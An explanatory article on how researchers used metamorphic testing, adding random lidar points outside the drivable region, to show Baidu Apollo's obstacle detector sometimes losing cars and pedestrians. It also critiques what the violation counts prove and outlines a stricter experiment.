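# Random lidar points that made Baidu Apollo miss obstacles

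## Lidar obstacle detection in Apollo and testing without known answers

Apollo is open-source self-driving software developed by the Chinese internet company Baidu. In March 2018, two software-testing researchers, Zhi Quan Zhou and Liqun Sun, reported to Baidu that adding random points to recorded laser scans could make Apollo miss cars and pedestrians on the road, even though every added point lay outside the area where a car can drive. Adding ten points to a scan of more than 100,000 was sometimes enough, and with 1,000 added points Apollo reported fewer obstacles in about a third of the scans.

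The result is surprising because one stage of Apollo is meant to filter out lidar points that lie off the road. Zhou and Sun had no list of the obstacles actually present in each scan, so they could not directly check whether Apollo's output was right.

### What a lidar frame contains

A lidar (short for "light detection and ranging") sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. The delay gives the distance to whatever the pulse hit, and the distance and the beam's direction together give a point in three-dimensional space. Apollo uses a Velodyne HDL-64E S3 lidar on the roof of the car. Apollo's *Installation guide of Velodyne HDL64E-S3* recommends mounting it at least 1.8 metres above the ground on a Lincoln MKZ.

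According to Velodyne's data sheet, *HDL-64E S3* (2019), the sensor has 64 laser channels in a head that spins 5 to 20 times a second. It covers the full circle around the car, from 2° above the horizontal to 24.9° below it, out to 120 metres. For each echo, it outputs a distance and an intensity, which measures how much laser light came back.

A lidar frame is the set of 3D points, each with a reflected intensity, that the scanner records in one turn of its head. Velodyne says the sensor outputs about 1.3 million points a second when it keeps one echo per pulse, and about 2.2 million when it keeps two. At ten turns a second, the lower rate gives 130,000 points a frame. *MODISSA* (2021), a paper on a research vehicle with two HDL-64E scanners, reports roughly the same number per rotation for each scanner at that speed. The frames that Zhou and Sun used normally held more than 100,000 points,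 so even 1,000 extra points made a frame less than 1% larger.

A lidar frame is a list of coordinates and intensities, with no labels to show whether a point belongs to a car or a hedge. The points also get sparser with distance. The beams are about 0.4° apart vertically, which leaves a gap of about 35 centimetres at 50 metres, so a standing adult at that distance appears in about five rows of points. Obstacle detection means working out what is on the road, and where, from data this sparse.

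### Apollo and the five stages of its lidar pipeline

Baidu opened its driving technology to outside developers in April 2017. That September, version 1.5 gave them access to obstacle perception and high-definition maps (Fortune, 2017). Version 2.0 was for simple urban roads. According to Apollo's release notes (*Releases*), a car running it could cruise, avoid collisions with obstacles, stop at traffic lights and change lanes. Because the code was public, researchers with no car and no connection to Baidu could test the obstacle detector on recorded frames, as Zhou and Sun did.

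Apollo detects obstacles with lidar and with radar and then merges the results. Baidu's developers describe the lidar part, in Apollo's *3D Obstacle Perception*, as a pipeline of five stages. This is the pipeline as it stood in early 2018:

1. The HDMap ROI filter marks which lidar points lie inside the drivable region, meaning the road surfaces and junctions on a high-definition map. (Apollo's own term for the drivable region is "region of interest", hence ROI.)
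2. Convolutional neural network segmentation picks out obstacles such as cars, trucks, bicycles and pedestrians from the points.
3. The MinBox builder puts a bounding box around each obstacle, including obstacles of which the laser caught only one side.
4. The HM object tracker links the detections in successive frames and estimates how each obstacle is moving.
5. Sequential type fusion smooths the type of each obstacle over time, so that a cyclist in one frame does not turn into a pedestrian in the next.

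A convolutional neural network is a program that learns to recognise patterns in a grid of numbers, usually from examples that people have labelled. This makes stage 2 hard to test, because no programmer wrote down a rule for what a pedestrian looks like in a lidar frame, so a tester has no such rule to check the output against.

### The test oracle problem

Testing a program requires an input and a way to tell whether the output for that input is correct, which software engineers call a test oracle. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to work by William Howden in 1978. Some oracles are trivial, such as checking that a list is in alphabetical order.

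For a lidar frame, the usual oracle is a person who looks at the points and draws a box around every obstacle. At ten frames a second, one hour of driving yields 36,000 frames. People cannot label that many for every test drive, and the frames they do label are a small sample of what a car will meet. The car needs a detector because it has no correct list of the obstacles around it. Barr and colleagues quote the computer scientist Elaine Weyuker, who described such software as programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place".

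Barr and colleagues describe substitutes for a human judge, such as the pseudo-oracle, a second program that another team writes independently for the same job, and regression testing, which uses an older version of the program as the standard for the new one. Neither looks very promising for Apollo. A second detector costs about as much to build as the first, and when the two disagree, the tester still has to find out which one is wrong. Regression testing misses any mistake that the older version also makes. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) reports that the oracle problem is still a major bottleneck in validating driving software when complete labels are missing.

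Fuzzing solves the other half of the problem, the supply of inputs. It means running a program repeatedly on generated inputs, often random ones, that its developers may not have expected. *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (Manès, Han and colleagues, 2018) credits the word "fuzz" to Miller and colleagues, who used it in 1990 for a program that fed streams of random characters to other programs. A computer can easily produce millions of such inputs, but testers then need a way to judge millions of outputs. Manès and colleagues note that the early fuzzers checked only whether the program crashed.

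Checking for crashes is convenient because a crash is a fault in nearly every program. Barr and colleagues call this kind of check an implicit oracle. But a detector that misses a pedestrian finishes normally and returns a well-formed list of obstacles that leaves the pedestrian out.

Modern fuzzers can detect more than crashes. *SoK* (2024), a review of how researchers evaluate fuzzers, notes that they can also use sanitizers, which watch a running program for errors such as illegal memory access, and differential testing, which compares programs that ought to agree. But sanitizers can't detect a missed pedestrian, and differential testing again requires a second detector. *SoK* (2026), a survey of fuzzing for computer hardware, gives the general rule that an oracle catches only failures that are observable and that someone has explicitly told it to check for. Fuzzing a lidar detector will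 therefore find little beyond crashes until someone supplies a check for lost obstacles.

### Metamorphic relations

Such a check can come from comparing two runs of the same program. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) observed in *Metamorphic Testing* that testers usually set a passing test aside because it has revealed no error. They proposed assuming that the program is faulty anyway and using the passing test to construct the next one.

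One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. For a large network no practical oracle exists, because confirming that a path is the shortest is about as hard as finding it. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x. A tester can run the program in both directions without knowing the true distance, and if the two results differ, the program is wrong.

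Such a property, which must hold between the outputs of two or more related runs of a program, is called a metamorphic relation. The textbook example, which *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) also uses, is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin x.

Suppose a program computes the sine with a formula that stops too early, x − x³/6 + x⁵/120, and the tester has no table of sines to check against. For x = 1 the program returns 0.8417, which looks plausible, but the tester cannot tell whether it is correct. The tester then runs the program on π − 1, about 2.1416, and gets 0.8800. The two outputs should be equal, and they differ by far more than rounding could explain, so the program has a fault.

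Segura and colleagues call the original input (here 1) the source test case and the input made from it by the rule (here π − 1) the follow-up test case. In the Apollo experiment, the source test case is a recorded lidar frame, and the follow-up is the same frame with random points added. A pair whose outputs break the relation is a violation.

For a function f and two inputs, the sine relation has the form

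if x₂ = π − x₁, then f(x₂) = f(x₁).

The "if" part tells the tester how to build the follow-up input, and the "then" part is what the tester checks. Segura and colleagues distinguish this kind of relation from an invariant, a property that each run must satisfy on its own. The faulty program satisfies the invariant "the sine lies between −1 and 1" in both runs, and the fault shows only when the tester compares them.

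A violation shows that at least one of the outputs is wrong, but not which one. In the example, both are wrong. The true value is 0.8415, so the first output is slightly off and the second is badly off. A pass shows much less, because even a program that returned 0 for every input would satisfy the sine relation.

The method also depends on the relation being true of what the program is supposed to do. The sine relation is a theorem, but for most software somebody has to judge whether a relation holds, using knowledge of the subject or the code. Barr and colleagues consider the automatic discovery of relations the method's biggest challenge. They also caution that some programs, including some machine-learning software, produce output that varies from run to run. Requiring exactly equal outputs is usually unsuitable for these programs, and testers have turned to looser relations, such as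 overlap between sets of results or a statistical comparison.

A metamorphic relation does not have to be an equation. Segura and colleagues use the example of a search engine, where adding a word to a query should not increase the number of results. They searched Google for "metamorphic" and got about 4.2 million results, then for "metamorphic testing" and got 8,380, so that pair passed. If the longer query had returned more results, they would have found a fault in the search engine, even though nobody can count the pages that really match.

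This works well with fuzzing, because a computer can make random changes to the input and check the output against the relation, all without a human judge.

### From the map to a relation

For Apollo, the relation is based on the ROI filter. Baidu's developers say this filter removes background objects, such as roadside buildings and trees, and leaves the points in the drivable region for later stages. The segmentation stage likewise outputs only obstacles inside that region.

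For example, a source frame might show a pedestrian on a crossing, and the follow-up frame might add individual points at random over the gardens beside the road and in the air above them. The follow-up frame keeps every point that the laser recorded from the pedestrian, with the same position and intensity, and nothing new lies between the pedestrian and the car. The added points are all outside the drivable region, so according to Baidu's description, the filter should exclude them and the later stages should process the same points as before.

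Zhou and Sun required only that every obstacle Apollo reports for the source frame also appear among the obstacles it reports for the follow-up frame. Read literally, that description would justify a stricter relation, with exactly the same obstacles for both frames. Under the weaker relation, extra obstacles in the follow-up frame do not count as a violation. A pedestrian whom Apollo misses in both frames does not count either, so the test cannot detect many possible errors.

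The weaker relation is easier to defend because it does not depend on one paragraph of documentation. Even someone who had never heard of the ROI filter could reasonably expect that a few stray points off the road would not make Apollo miss a pedestrian on it.

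## The 2018 experiment: random points added outside the drivable region

Zhou and Sun (2019), in *Metamorphic Testing of Driverless Cars*, named this relation MR1 and stated it for a source frame A and a follow-up frame A′ that has a small number of added points. O is the set of obstacles that Apollo finds in A, and O′ is the set it finds in A′. MR1 requires that

O ⊆ O′,

which means that O must be a subset of O′.

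The researchers had a physical reason to expect MR1 to hold, in addition to Baidu's description of the ROI filter. The extra points could represent small airborne particles or sensor noise, and neither should make an obstacle on the road undetectable. As an extreme example, they said that a small insect 100 metres away and off the road should not stop the car from detecting a pedestrian in front of it.

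I find no gap in that reasoning for a handful of points.

Any sensor that takes more than a million measurements a second will sometimes get ten of them wrong. A thousand isolated echoes in a single sweep would take something like dust or snow, which would also cause echoes over the road. For larger numbers of points, MR1 therefore depends more on Baidu's description of the filter, according to which it should exclude any number of stray points.

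The added points are also somewhat artificial noise. A real insect would intercept a laser pulse, so its echo would often replace the echo from the wall behind it, but a follow-up frame contains both. And a random position usually falls between the 64 vertical angles at which the sensor's lasers point, so no real echo could have come from exactly there.

### Earlier tests of autonomous machines, and the choice of Apollo

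Other researchers had already used metamorphic relations to test autonomous machines. A group at the Fraunhofer Center for Experimental Software Engineering in Maryland flew simulated drones among obstacles, then rotated or shifted the whole scene and flew them again. The drones should have behaved the same way in both scenes, but sometimes they didn't. One fault was in the algorithm for sensing and avoiding obstacles, which was sensitive to certain numerical values and could make a drone crash.

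Another failure appeared only after hundreds of runs with different rotations. The researchers had rotated every object in the scene except the sun, so in some orientations a shadow fell on the landing pad and the drone had trouble landing. This was a real weakness in the drone's vision system, and the group solved it with a sensor that was less sensitive to lighting. But it was not the weakness they had set out to test, because they had unintentionally changed the lighting between the two scenes. Anyone who compares two runs of a program has to watch for unintended differences like this. The Apollo experiment is simpler in that respect, since the follow-up frame is the same list of points with n more entries.

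Researchers at the University of Virginia and Columbia University had tested three neural networks that compute a steering angle from camera pictures. They altered the pictures to imitate bad weather or a distorted lens, checked whether the steering angle stayed similar, and found many pictures that caused dangerous steering errors. The networks had done well in the Udacity self-driving challenge, a public competition, but they did not control real cars. Zhou and Sun also pointed out that such a network is only one part of a car's perception software.

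The researchers chose Apollo because they wanted to test a complete system that was in use. Baidu used Apollo as the onboard software in its own self-driving vehicles and told users they could build autonomous cars with it.

Their article opens with the crash of 18 March 2018, in which a self-driving Uber SUV struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The SUV carried the same type of Velodyne lidar that Apollo uses. Velodyne said its sensor could image her clearly in that situation, but the rest of the system had to interpret the data and decide whether to brake. This raised the question of whether software could misread good lidar data so badly that a car would miss a pedestrian.

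Zhou and Sun had no access to Uber's software, so their experiment provides no evidence about what went wrong in the Tempe crash. They had reported their findings to Baidu eight days before the crash, so it can't have prompted the experiment.

### Which parts of Apollo they ran

Zhou and Sun tested only the lidar part of Apollo's obstacle perception, but they thought their method would also work for radar, cameras, and the merging of lidar and radar results.

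They ran the first three stages of the lidar part, which they considered the most critical and fundamental: the ROI filter, the segmentation network and the bounding-box builder. They left out the object tracker and the stage that smooths obstacle types over time.

Without these two stages, Apollo had to detect obstacles from each frame alone and could not use the previous frame to fill in one it had missed. The experiment therefore counts a pedestrian who disappears from the output for a tenth of a second the same as one who would remain undetected.

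They describe the work as a kind of negative testing, which checks that a program does nothing it shouldn't when the input is unexpected, and usually involves random events. Positive testing checks that a program does what it should when the input is normal. They think development organisations often skip negative testing because of deadlines and limited resources.

### The recording, the frames and the added points

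Zhou and Sun took their test data from Baidu's Apollo Data Open Platform, which offered demonstration recordings of real scenes. They downloaded the main file, an 8.93 GB recording named demo-sensor-demo-apollo-1.5.bag. It included lidar data that Baidu's engineers had collected with the Velodyne sensor on the morning of 6 September 2017.

The frames come from Baidu's own recording, so the missed obstacles can't be explained by a sensor or mounting that Apollo was not built for. However, all the frames come from a single morning.

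For each series of the experiment, they did the following:

1. They drew 1,000 frames at random from the recording. These were the source frames.
2. They ran Apollo on each source frame to identify the drivable region and to get O, the set of detected obstacles.
3. They made a follow-up frame by adding n points at random positions outside that region.
4. They ran Apollo on the follow-up frame to get O′.
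5. They compared O with O′.

The experiment had three series, with n = 10, n = 100 and n = 1,000. Each used 1,000 newly drawn source frames and 1,000 follow-up frames, for a total of (1,000 + 1,000) × 3 = 6,000 runs.

In step 2, the testers used Apollo's own boundary for the drivable region. If they had used a different map, a small disagreement between the two maps could have put some of the "outside" points inside Apollo's drivable region.

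The researchers gave each added point a random height between those of the lowest and highest points in the source frame. That range is fairly narrow because the sensor's uppermost beam points only 2° above the horizontal. Even at 120 metres, it reaches only about 4 metres above the sensor, or roughly 6 metres above level ground. The added points were therefore at heights where hedges, walls and parked cars produce real echoes. The researchers generated the points' intensities in a similar way.

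The added points were therefore all within the height range of the real ones. As a group, though, the added points would not look much like real echoes, which lie along the ground and on the surfaces of objects.

Zhou and Sun say only that each point's horizontal position had to be outside the drivable region. When they justify MR1, they write of particles and noise "in the air far from the ROI", but the procedure they describe sets no minimum distance, so some of the points could have been just beyond the kerb.

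Most of the added points would have been far from the road and from each other. Suppose they were spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 120 metres, the sensor's full range, which has an area of about 45,000 square metres. Ten points would average one for every 4,500 square metres, more than half a football pitch. With 1,000 points, there would be one for every 45 square metres, so neighbouring points would typically be several metres apart, and they would also differ in height. Points scattered this way do not resemble a car or a person, and the testers did not try to arrange them into a shape that the network might detect as an object.

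### Counting obstacles instead of matching them

To check MR1 exactly, a tester has to decide whether each obstacle in O is also in O′. Apollo outputs a set of boxes, and a box might shift or change size a little between the two frames, so the tester would need a rule for how much two boxes can differ and still count as the same obstacle.

Zhou and Sun avoided this, for ease of implementation, by comparing only the number of obstacles in each set, written |O| and |O′|. The reasoning takes two steps:

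if O ⊆ O′, then |O| ≤ |O′|;

therefore, if |O| > |O′|, then O is not a subset of O′.

Suppose Apollo reports five obstacles for the source frame and four for the follow-up frame. At least one of the five must be missing from the follow-up results, however the tester matches them up. A pair of frames that satisfies MR1 therefore never fails this check.

A pair can break MR1 without a drop in the count. If Apollo loses a pedestrian and also reports a cyclist who was not in O, the count stays at five and the pair passes the check. More pairs may therefore have broken MR1 than Zhou and Sun counted. It is harder to determine what a drop in the count implies about real obstacles on the road.

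### The number of violations

| Added points (n) | Share of a 100,000-point frame | Pairs compared | Violations | Violation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1,000 | 27 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 121 | 12.1% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 335 | 33.5% |

Zhou and Sun found these results "quite surprising". They interpreted the rates as the probability that random points could cause a driverless car to miss an obstacle on the road, which was 2.7% for ten points and 33.5% for 1,000. The rates measure only the share of frame pairs for which three stages of the lidar software reported fewer obstacles after the points were added.

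The violation rate rises much more slowly than the number of points. Increasing the points from 10 to 100 multiplies the rate by about 4.5, and increasing them from 100 to 1,000 multiplies it by about 2.8.

A simple model shows how slow this is. Suppose that every added point has the same small chance p of causing a violation, whatever the frame and whatever the other points do. The chance that n points cause at least one is then

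1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

A rate of 2.7% for ten points gives p ≈ 0.27%. With that value, 100 points should produce violations in about 24% of pairs, and 1,000 points in about 94%. The experiment gave 12.1% and 33.5%, so the model is wrong.

One plausible reason is that frames differ in how easily Apollo loses an obstacle in them. Apollo is unlikely to miss a single car close to the sensor, but a frame with several faint, distant objects may include one that it only just detects. A small number of extra points would quickly cause misses in frames of the second kind, and adding more would have little effect on the first kind. Comparing obstacle counts could also contribute, if adding more points sometimes makes Apollo report additional obstacles that offset the lost ones. Or some of the 27 violations in the first series may have had nothing to do with the added points, in which case the estimate of p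 is too high. The three totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Cars, pedestrians, cyclists and unknown obstacles

Apollo sorts the obstacles it detects into four types and draws a coloured box around each: green for cars, pink for pedestrians, blue for cyclists and purple for unknown. Zhou and Sun found violations for all four types. Cars had the highest error rate, followed by pedestrians, cyclists and unknown obstacles.

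The rates are shares of frame pairs and don't account for how many obstacles of each type a frame contains, so they don't show that Apollo loses a given car more easily than a given pedestrian. A street with ten cars and one pedestrian gives Apollo ten chances to lose a car and only one to lose a pedestrian. The order of the four types may simply reflect the traffic that morning.

The count for one type can also fall without any obstacle disappearing. If Apollo finds the same pedestrian in both frames but labels the second box "unknown", the pedestrian count falls by one and the unknown count rises by one. In normal operation, the type-smoothing stage is meant to suppress such label changes, but it was one of the two stages the testers left out. Label changes don't affect the overall counts of 27, 121 and 335.

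### Two frames before and after

Zhou and Sun published pictures of two of the pairs. In the first pair, Apollo detected three cars inside the drivable region of the source frame. After they added 1,000 random points outside the region, it detected none of the cars.

The second pair had only ten added points. A small pink mark shows a pedestrian inside the drivable region in the picture of the source frame, but the mark is missing from the picture of the follow-up frame.

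The pictures show which obstacles Apollo lost, which the counts do not. They also show that one violation can involve several obstacles, since the pair with the three missing cars adds only one to the total of 335. The pedestrian is the more troubling case, because ten points are about one in ten thousand of those in the frame, and ten stray echoes are easy to imagine on an ordinary drive. But these are two pairs out of 483 violations, and authors tend to choose clear examples, so a typical violation may look less dramatic.

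## What the violation counts do and do not prove

Zhou and Sun interpreted each violation as a missed obstacle on the road, but they observed only that Apollo's output contained fewer boxes. Nobody had labelled the frames, so a box could surround a real car, part of a car, or nothing. The number of boxes can therefore fall without Apollo missing any road user.

### What a drop in the count means

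These invented examples show how the count check can go right or wrong:

| On the road | Boxes in source frame | Boxes in follow-up frame | Count check | Road user lost? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car, cyclist | Car, cyclist | Cyclist | Violation (2 → 1) | Yes |
| Car, cyclist | Car, cyclist | Cyclist, false object | Pass (2 → 2) | Yes |
| Two pedestrians side by side | One box each | One box around both | Violation (2 → 1) | No |
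| Car | Car, false object | Car | Violation (2 → 1) | No |

A test that passes even though the detector lost a car is arguably the worst outcome in the table. Camera-based detectors can swap objects in a similar way. *Why Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2022) gives the example of Mask R-CNN, a network that finds objects in pictures. The network detected three out of four people in each of several similar images but missed a different person each time, so a tester who only counted boxes would have seen no change.

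The check can also flag harmless changes. If Apollo draws one box around two pedestrians instead of one around each, the car still detects an obstacle to stop for. If a false object disappears, the output with the added points is better than the output without them.

The 335 violations at 1,000 points are neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of frames in which Apollo lost a real road user. If MR1 is a fair requirement, each violation shows that at least one of the two outputs is wrong, which is enough for a bug report. Supporting the claim that the points hid people and cars requires inspecting what disappeared.

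The two published pairs appear to show Apollo missing real obstacles. The evidence for the other 481 violations is only indirect. Drops in the count were most common for cars and least common for "unknown" obstacles. If most violations were false objects disappearing, the opposite would probably be true, since a detector that mistakes a bush for an obstacle is unlikely to label it a car. This evidence is weak because the ranking depends heavily on the traffic.

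### How precise the rates are

The three rates also have sampling error. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of underlying rates that fit the observed number of violations reasonably well. The Wilson interval is a good choice here because it still works when the rate is close to zero. For an observed rate r in N pairs, its two ends are

(r + z²/2N ± z√(r(1 − r)/N + z²/4N²)) / (1 + z²/N), with z = 1.96.

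With r = 0.027 and N = 1,000, this gives 1.9% to 3.9%.

The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, which is doubtful for frames from one recording. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 36 km/h moves one metre between frames, so the same parked van can appear in dozens of them. The 27 violations at ten points might come from 27 different situations, or from two or three objects that the lidar recorded repeatedly.

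The last column below shows what happens if 1,000 frames contain only as much information as 100 unrelated scenes. The number 100 is a guess for illustration.

| Added points | Violation rate | 95% interval, 1,000 independent pairs | 95% interval, equivalent of 100 pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.7% | 1.9–3.9% | 0.9–8.0% |
| 100 | 12.1% | 10.2–14.3% | 7.1–19.9% |
| 1,000 | 33.5% | 30.6–36.5% | 25.0–43.2% |

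Even with the wider intervals, the rate at 1,000 points is clearly higher than the rate at ten. But neither set of intervals accounts for variation between recordings. The rates might be quite different in another city, or on the same streets in the rain, and we can't estimate how different from a single morning's data.

### Why the rate rises so slowly

The model of independent points predicts rates of 24% at 100 points and 94% at 1,000. The observed rates are far lower, and sampling error can't explain the difference. Even if the true rate at ten points were 0.9%, the bottom of the wider interval, the model would still predict about 60% at 1,000.

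Some violations may have had nothing to do with the added points. If Apollo's output varies enough between runs to lower the obstacle count in 1.6% of pairs, and each added point has a 0.11% chance of causing a violation, the predicted rates match those observed at ten and 100 points. But the predicted rate at 1,000 points is 68%, about twice the observed rate, so variation between runs can't be the whole explanation.

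A fragile subset of frames works better, although a simple division into fragile and robust frames doesn't. If a third of the frames were equally fragile and the rest never failed, matching the results at ten and 1,000 points would require about 19% at 100, which is well above 12.1%. The fragile frames would have to differ among themselves. For example, suppose that:

- in 9% of frames, each point has a 3% chance of causing a violation;
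- in 40% of frames, each point has a 0.1% chance;
- in the other 51%, the points never cause one.

This model predicts 2.8%, 12.4% and 34.3%, which is very close to the results. That isn't surprising, since it has four adjustable numbers and only three rates to match. It does show that a mixture of easy and difficult scenes is enough to explain the slow rise. If the model is roughly right, about half the frames would have no risk and a few would fail after a handful of points, so 33.5% is not the risk in a typical scene.

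Apollo could also have gained boxes in frames where it lost obstacles, which would hide the losses and flatten the curve. Later tests of Apollo did report false alarms. But this masking would have to be very common to account for the whole gap. If Apollo lost an obstacle in 94% of frames at 1,000 points, then in about 60% of all frames it would also have had to gain enough boxes to hide the loss. A tester could check this by matching the boxes in the two outputs and counting gains and losses separately.

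### The missing null run

Zhou and Sun's article does not report any null runs. These are repeat runs on an unchanged frame, and they measure how much the output varies by itself. Without them, a reader can't tell how many of the 27 violations at ten added points would have happened if the researchers had added none.

Software testers call a test flaky if running it twice on the same program can give different results. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) advises researchers to assume that all tests are flaky. It also distinguishes random variation from variation caused by data kept from an earlier run, and recommends starting each test from exactly the same state. If a comparison always runs the source frame first and Apollo keeps some data in memory from that run, the follow-up output could differ for that reason alone.

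A neural network's output can vary randomly even when its weights are fixed. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that usually runs neural networks, performs many additions in parallel, and in some programs their order depends on which part of the chip finishes first.

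In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in a small neural network that sorts scientific papers by subject. When an operation added numbers in a varying order, about 12% of the output values changed between runs, and the average relative difference was 2.6 parts in a million. With a fixed order, the outputs were identical. They also tested the operations that the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used neural-network library, lists as able to vary between runs, and only a handful did.

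Rounding differences of 2.6 parts in a million rarely change what a detector reports. Suppose it reports an obstacle whenever a score exceeds 0.5. Rounding can change that decision only if the score is within about 0.0000013 of the threshold. If scores were spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each frame produced 1,000 of them, rounding would change a decision in roughly one frame in 400. Most of those changes would probably not remove an obstacle, so rounding is an unlikely explanation for 27 violations in 1,000 pairs.

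Tiny differences can grow, however. Many detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object, sort them by score and discard the duplicates. In a case study in *Toward Reproducible Cross-Backend Compatibility for Deep Learning* (2025), a detector ranked boxes with nearly identical scores in a different order on different computing set-ups, so it kept different boxes. Using position to break ties in score fixed the problem.

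That case involved a change of set-up, but Zhou and Sun could have run both frames of each pair on the same computer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) says that repeat runs on a single device typically give identical results. According to *INT8 Quantization Makes ARM Edge Inference Dispatch-Invariant* (2026), the documentation for cuDNN, Nvidia's neural-network library, states that none of its routines guarantee identical results across different types of GPU. A null run should therefore use the same machine as the run it checks.

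Complete driving systems vary much more from run to run. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of its simulated driving tests were flaky. *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study by Osikowicz and colleagues in which about a third of the scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator were potentially flaky. These percentages are a reason to do null runs on Apollo's detector, but they don't predict the results, because the simulations have many sources of variation that a recorded lidar frame lacks.

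The series with ten added points can serve as a rough baseline. Variation between runs doesn't depend on how many points the testers later add, so it should contribute about equally to all three series. It therefore can't account for much more than the 2.7% violation rate observed at ten points. Subtracting 2.7 percentage points from the other two rates leaves about 9 at 100 added points and 31 at 1,000. Unless the set-up changed between series, the added points must have caused most of the violations in those two series.

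The result for ten points is less secure. If 1,000 null runs produced no drops in the count, the 95% interval for the null rate would end at about 0.4%, and 27 violations would clearly exceed that. If they produced 20 drops, the difference between 20 and 27 could easily be due to chance. A few repeat runs on the frame with the vanished pedestrian would have shown whether she also vanished with no points added.

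If the output varied at random and the added points had no effect, the number of detected obstacles would rise between the source and follow-up frames about as often as it fell. Many more falls than rises would suggest that the points tend to make Apollo miss obstacles.

### Whether such points could occur on a road

Even unrealistic added points can show that Apollo behaves differently from its documentation, but the points must be realistic for the experiment to provide evidence about danger on the road.

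By default, Apollo does not extend the drivable region beyond the edge on the map, and it divides the area into cells 25 centimetres wide. A point half a metre from a pedestrian at the edge of a crossing can therefore count as outside the region.

Few of the added points would have landed within a metre of the road. If a straight road 10 metres wide crosses a circle with a radius of 120 metres, and points are scattered evenly over the rest of the circle, about 1.1% of them land that close. With ten points, roughly one frame in nine contains such a point, and with 1,000 points a typical frame contains about 11. Some violations could therefore come from points right next to an obstacle, which would be much less surprising than an effect from 100 metres away. The published totals don't separate violations caused by nearby points from those caused by distant ones.

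Some random positions would also be behind a wall or inside a parked van, where the laser pulse would not reach. In *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Jiachen Sun, Yulong Cao and colleagues treat this blocking and the thinning of points with distance as physical rules that lidar data must obey. They found that three types of detector, including the one in Apollo 5.0, generally ignored both rules. Such a detector may have no good way to reject an impossible point, but this doesn't make the point more likely to occur.

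People who train detectors face the same problem. *LiDAR Aug* (Fang, 2021) criticises the common practice of copying objects from one frame into another without considering what they would hide. Removing points is more physically plausible than adding them, because a real pulse can fail to return. *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection* (2024) found that removing two points could noticeably worsen detection.

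False echoes from real lidars usually have a pattern. A draft ISO standard for testing lidars, DIS 13228, has separate tests for interference, interstitial points, ghost points and blooming. Interstitial points appear between a near object and a far one when a beam catches the edge of the near object. Ghost points typically come from reflections, and blooming makes a very bright reflector look larger than it is. None of these would scatter points evenly through the air around a car. The random points are best seen as a stress test, and a fairly mild one when only ten are added.

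### Why 2.7% is not the risk on a drive

The experiment did not measure how often a real frame contains ten such points, and without that rate, the 2.7% figure for altered frames cannot be converted into a risk on the road.

It also matters how long an obstacle stays missing. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for five seconds, or 50 frames, with ten stray points in each frame, and Apollo misses her in 2.7% of frames. That rate is probably too high for one pedestrian, since it covers the loss of any obstacle in the frame. If the misses are independent, there is about a 75% chance that Apollo misses her at least once, but less than a one-in-a-million chance that it misses her for five frames in a row, or half a second. If the misses all come from the same difficult view of the same person, though, Apollo might miss her for the full five seconds in 2.7% of such encounters. The experiment can't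 distinguish these cases because it tested each frame separately, without the object tracker. A complete car may also have radar as a backup.

Some obstacles matter much more than others. *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (2022) argues that standard accuracy scores may not reflect safety well, because missing a nearby pedestrian in the car's path is far worse than most other errors. A violation in the Apollo experiment could be a miss of that kind, or it could be a missed parked car 60 metres away.

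*Safety-Critical Oracles for Metamorphic Testing* (Speth, Trien and colleagues, 2025) shows how much a failure count can depend on which errors are included. The researchers ran half a million metamorphic tests on five lidar detectors. A check based on how well the boxes overlapped found about 48,000 failures. When they counted only cases in which a detector wrongly moved a road user's box out of the car's own lane, 342 remained, or about one in 140. The ratio for Apollo could be quite different, because the study used other detectors and alterations. Still, it would be unwise to assume that most of the 483 violations involved something directly in front of the car.

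### A stricter version of the experiment

Most of these gaps could be closed without a test car or a fully labelled dataset:

1. **Add null runs.** Run every source frame several times on the same computer, resetting the software each time. Then run each follow-up frame equally often. An obstacle counts as lost only if Apollo finds it consistently in the source frame and consistently misses it in the follow-up.

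2. **Match the boxes.** The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a car's box is 4 metres by 2 and shifts lengthwise by half a metre, the boxes share 7 square metres out of 9, which gives 0.78. A pedestrian's box 60 centimetres square that shifts by 30 centimetres scores only 0.33, so pedestrians need a lower threshold or a limit on distance instead. The tester should record losses, gains, merged boxes and changes of type separately.

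3. **Label a sample.** A person should look at every pair in which a box disappears and decide whether it contained a real road user. For 483 pairs at ten minutes each, that would take about 80 hours. A few hundred randomly chosen passing pairs would show what the matching had missed.

4. **Use several recordings.** They should cover different places, traffic and weather. The tester should calculate the uncertainty from the differences between recordings, not by treating neighbouring frames as independent.

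5. **Find the points responsible.** Start with 1,000 added points and remove them in groups for as long as the obstacle stays missing. Programmers call this delta debugging. It can go wrong if the output varies between runs, a problem that *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) addresses for a lift-dispatching system and a mobile robot. The positions of the remaining points would show whether the effect comes from the kerb or from far away.

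## How points outside the drivable region could affect detections inside it

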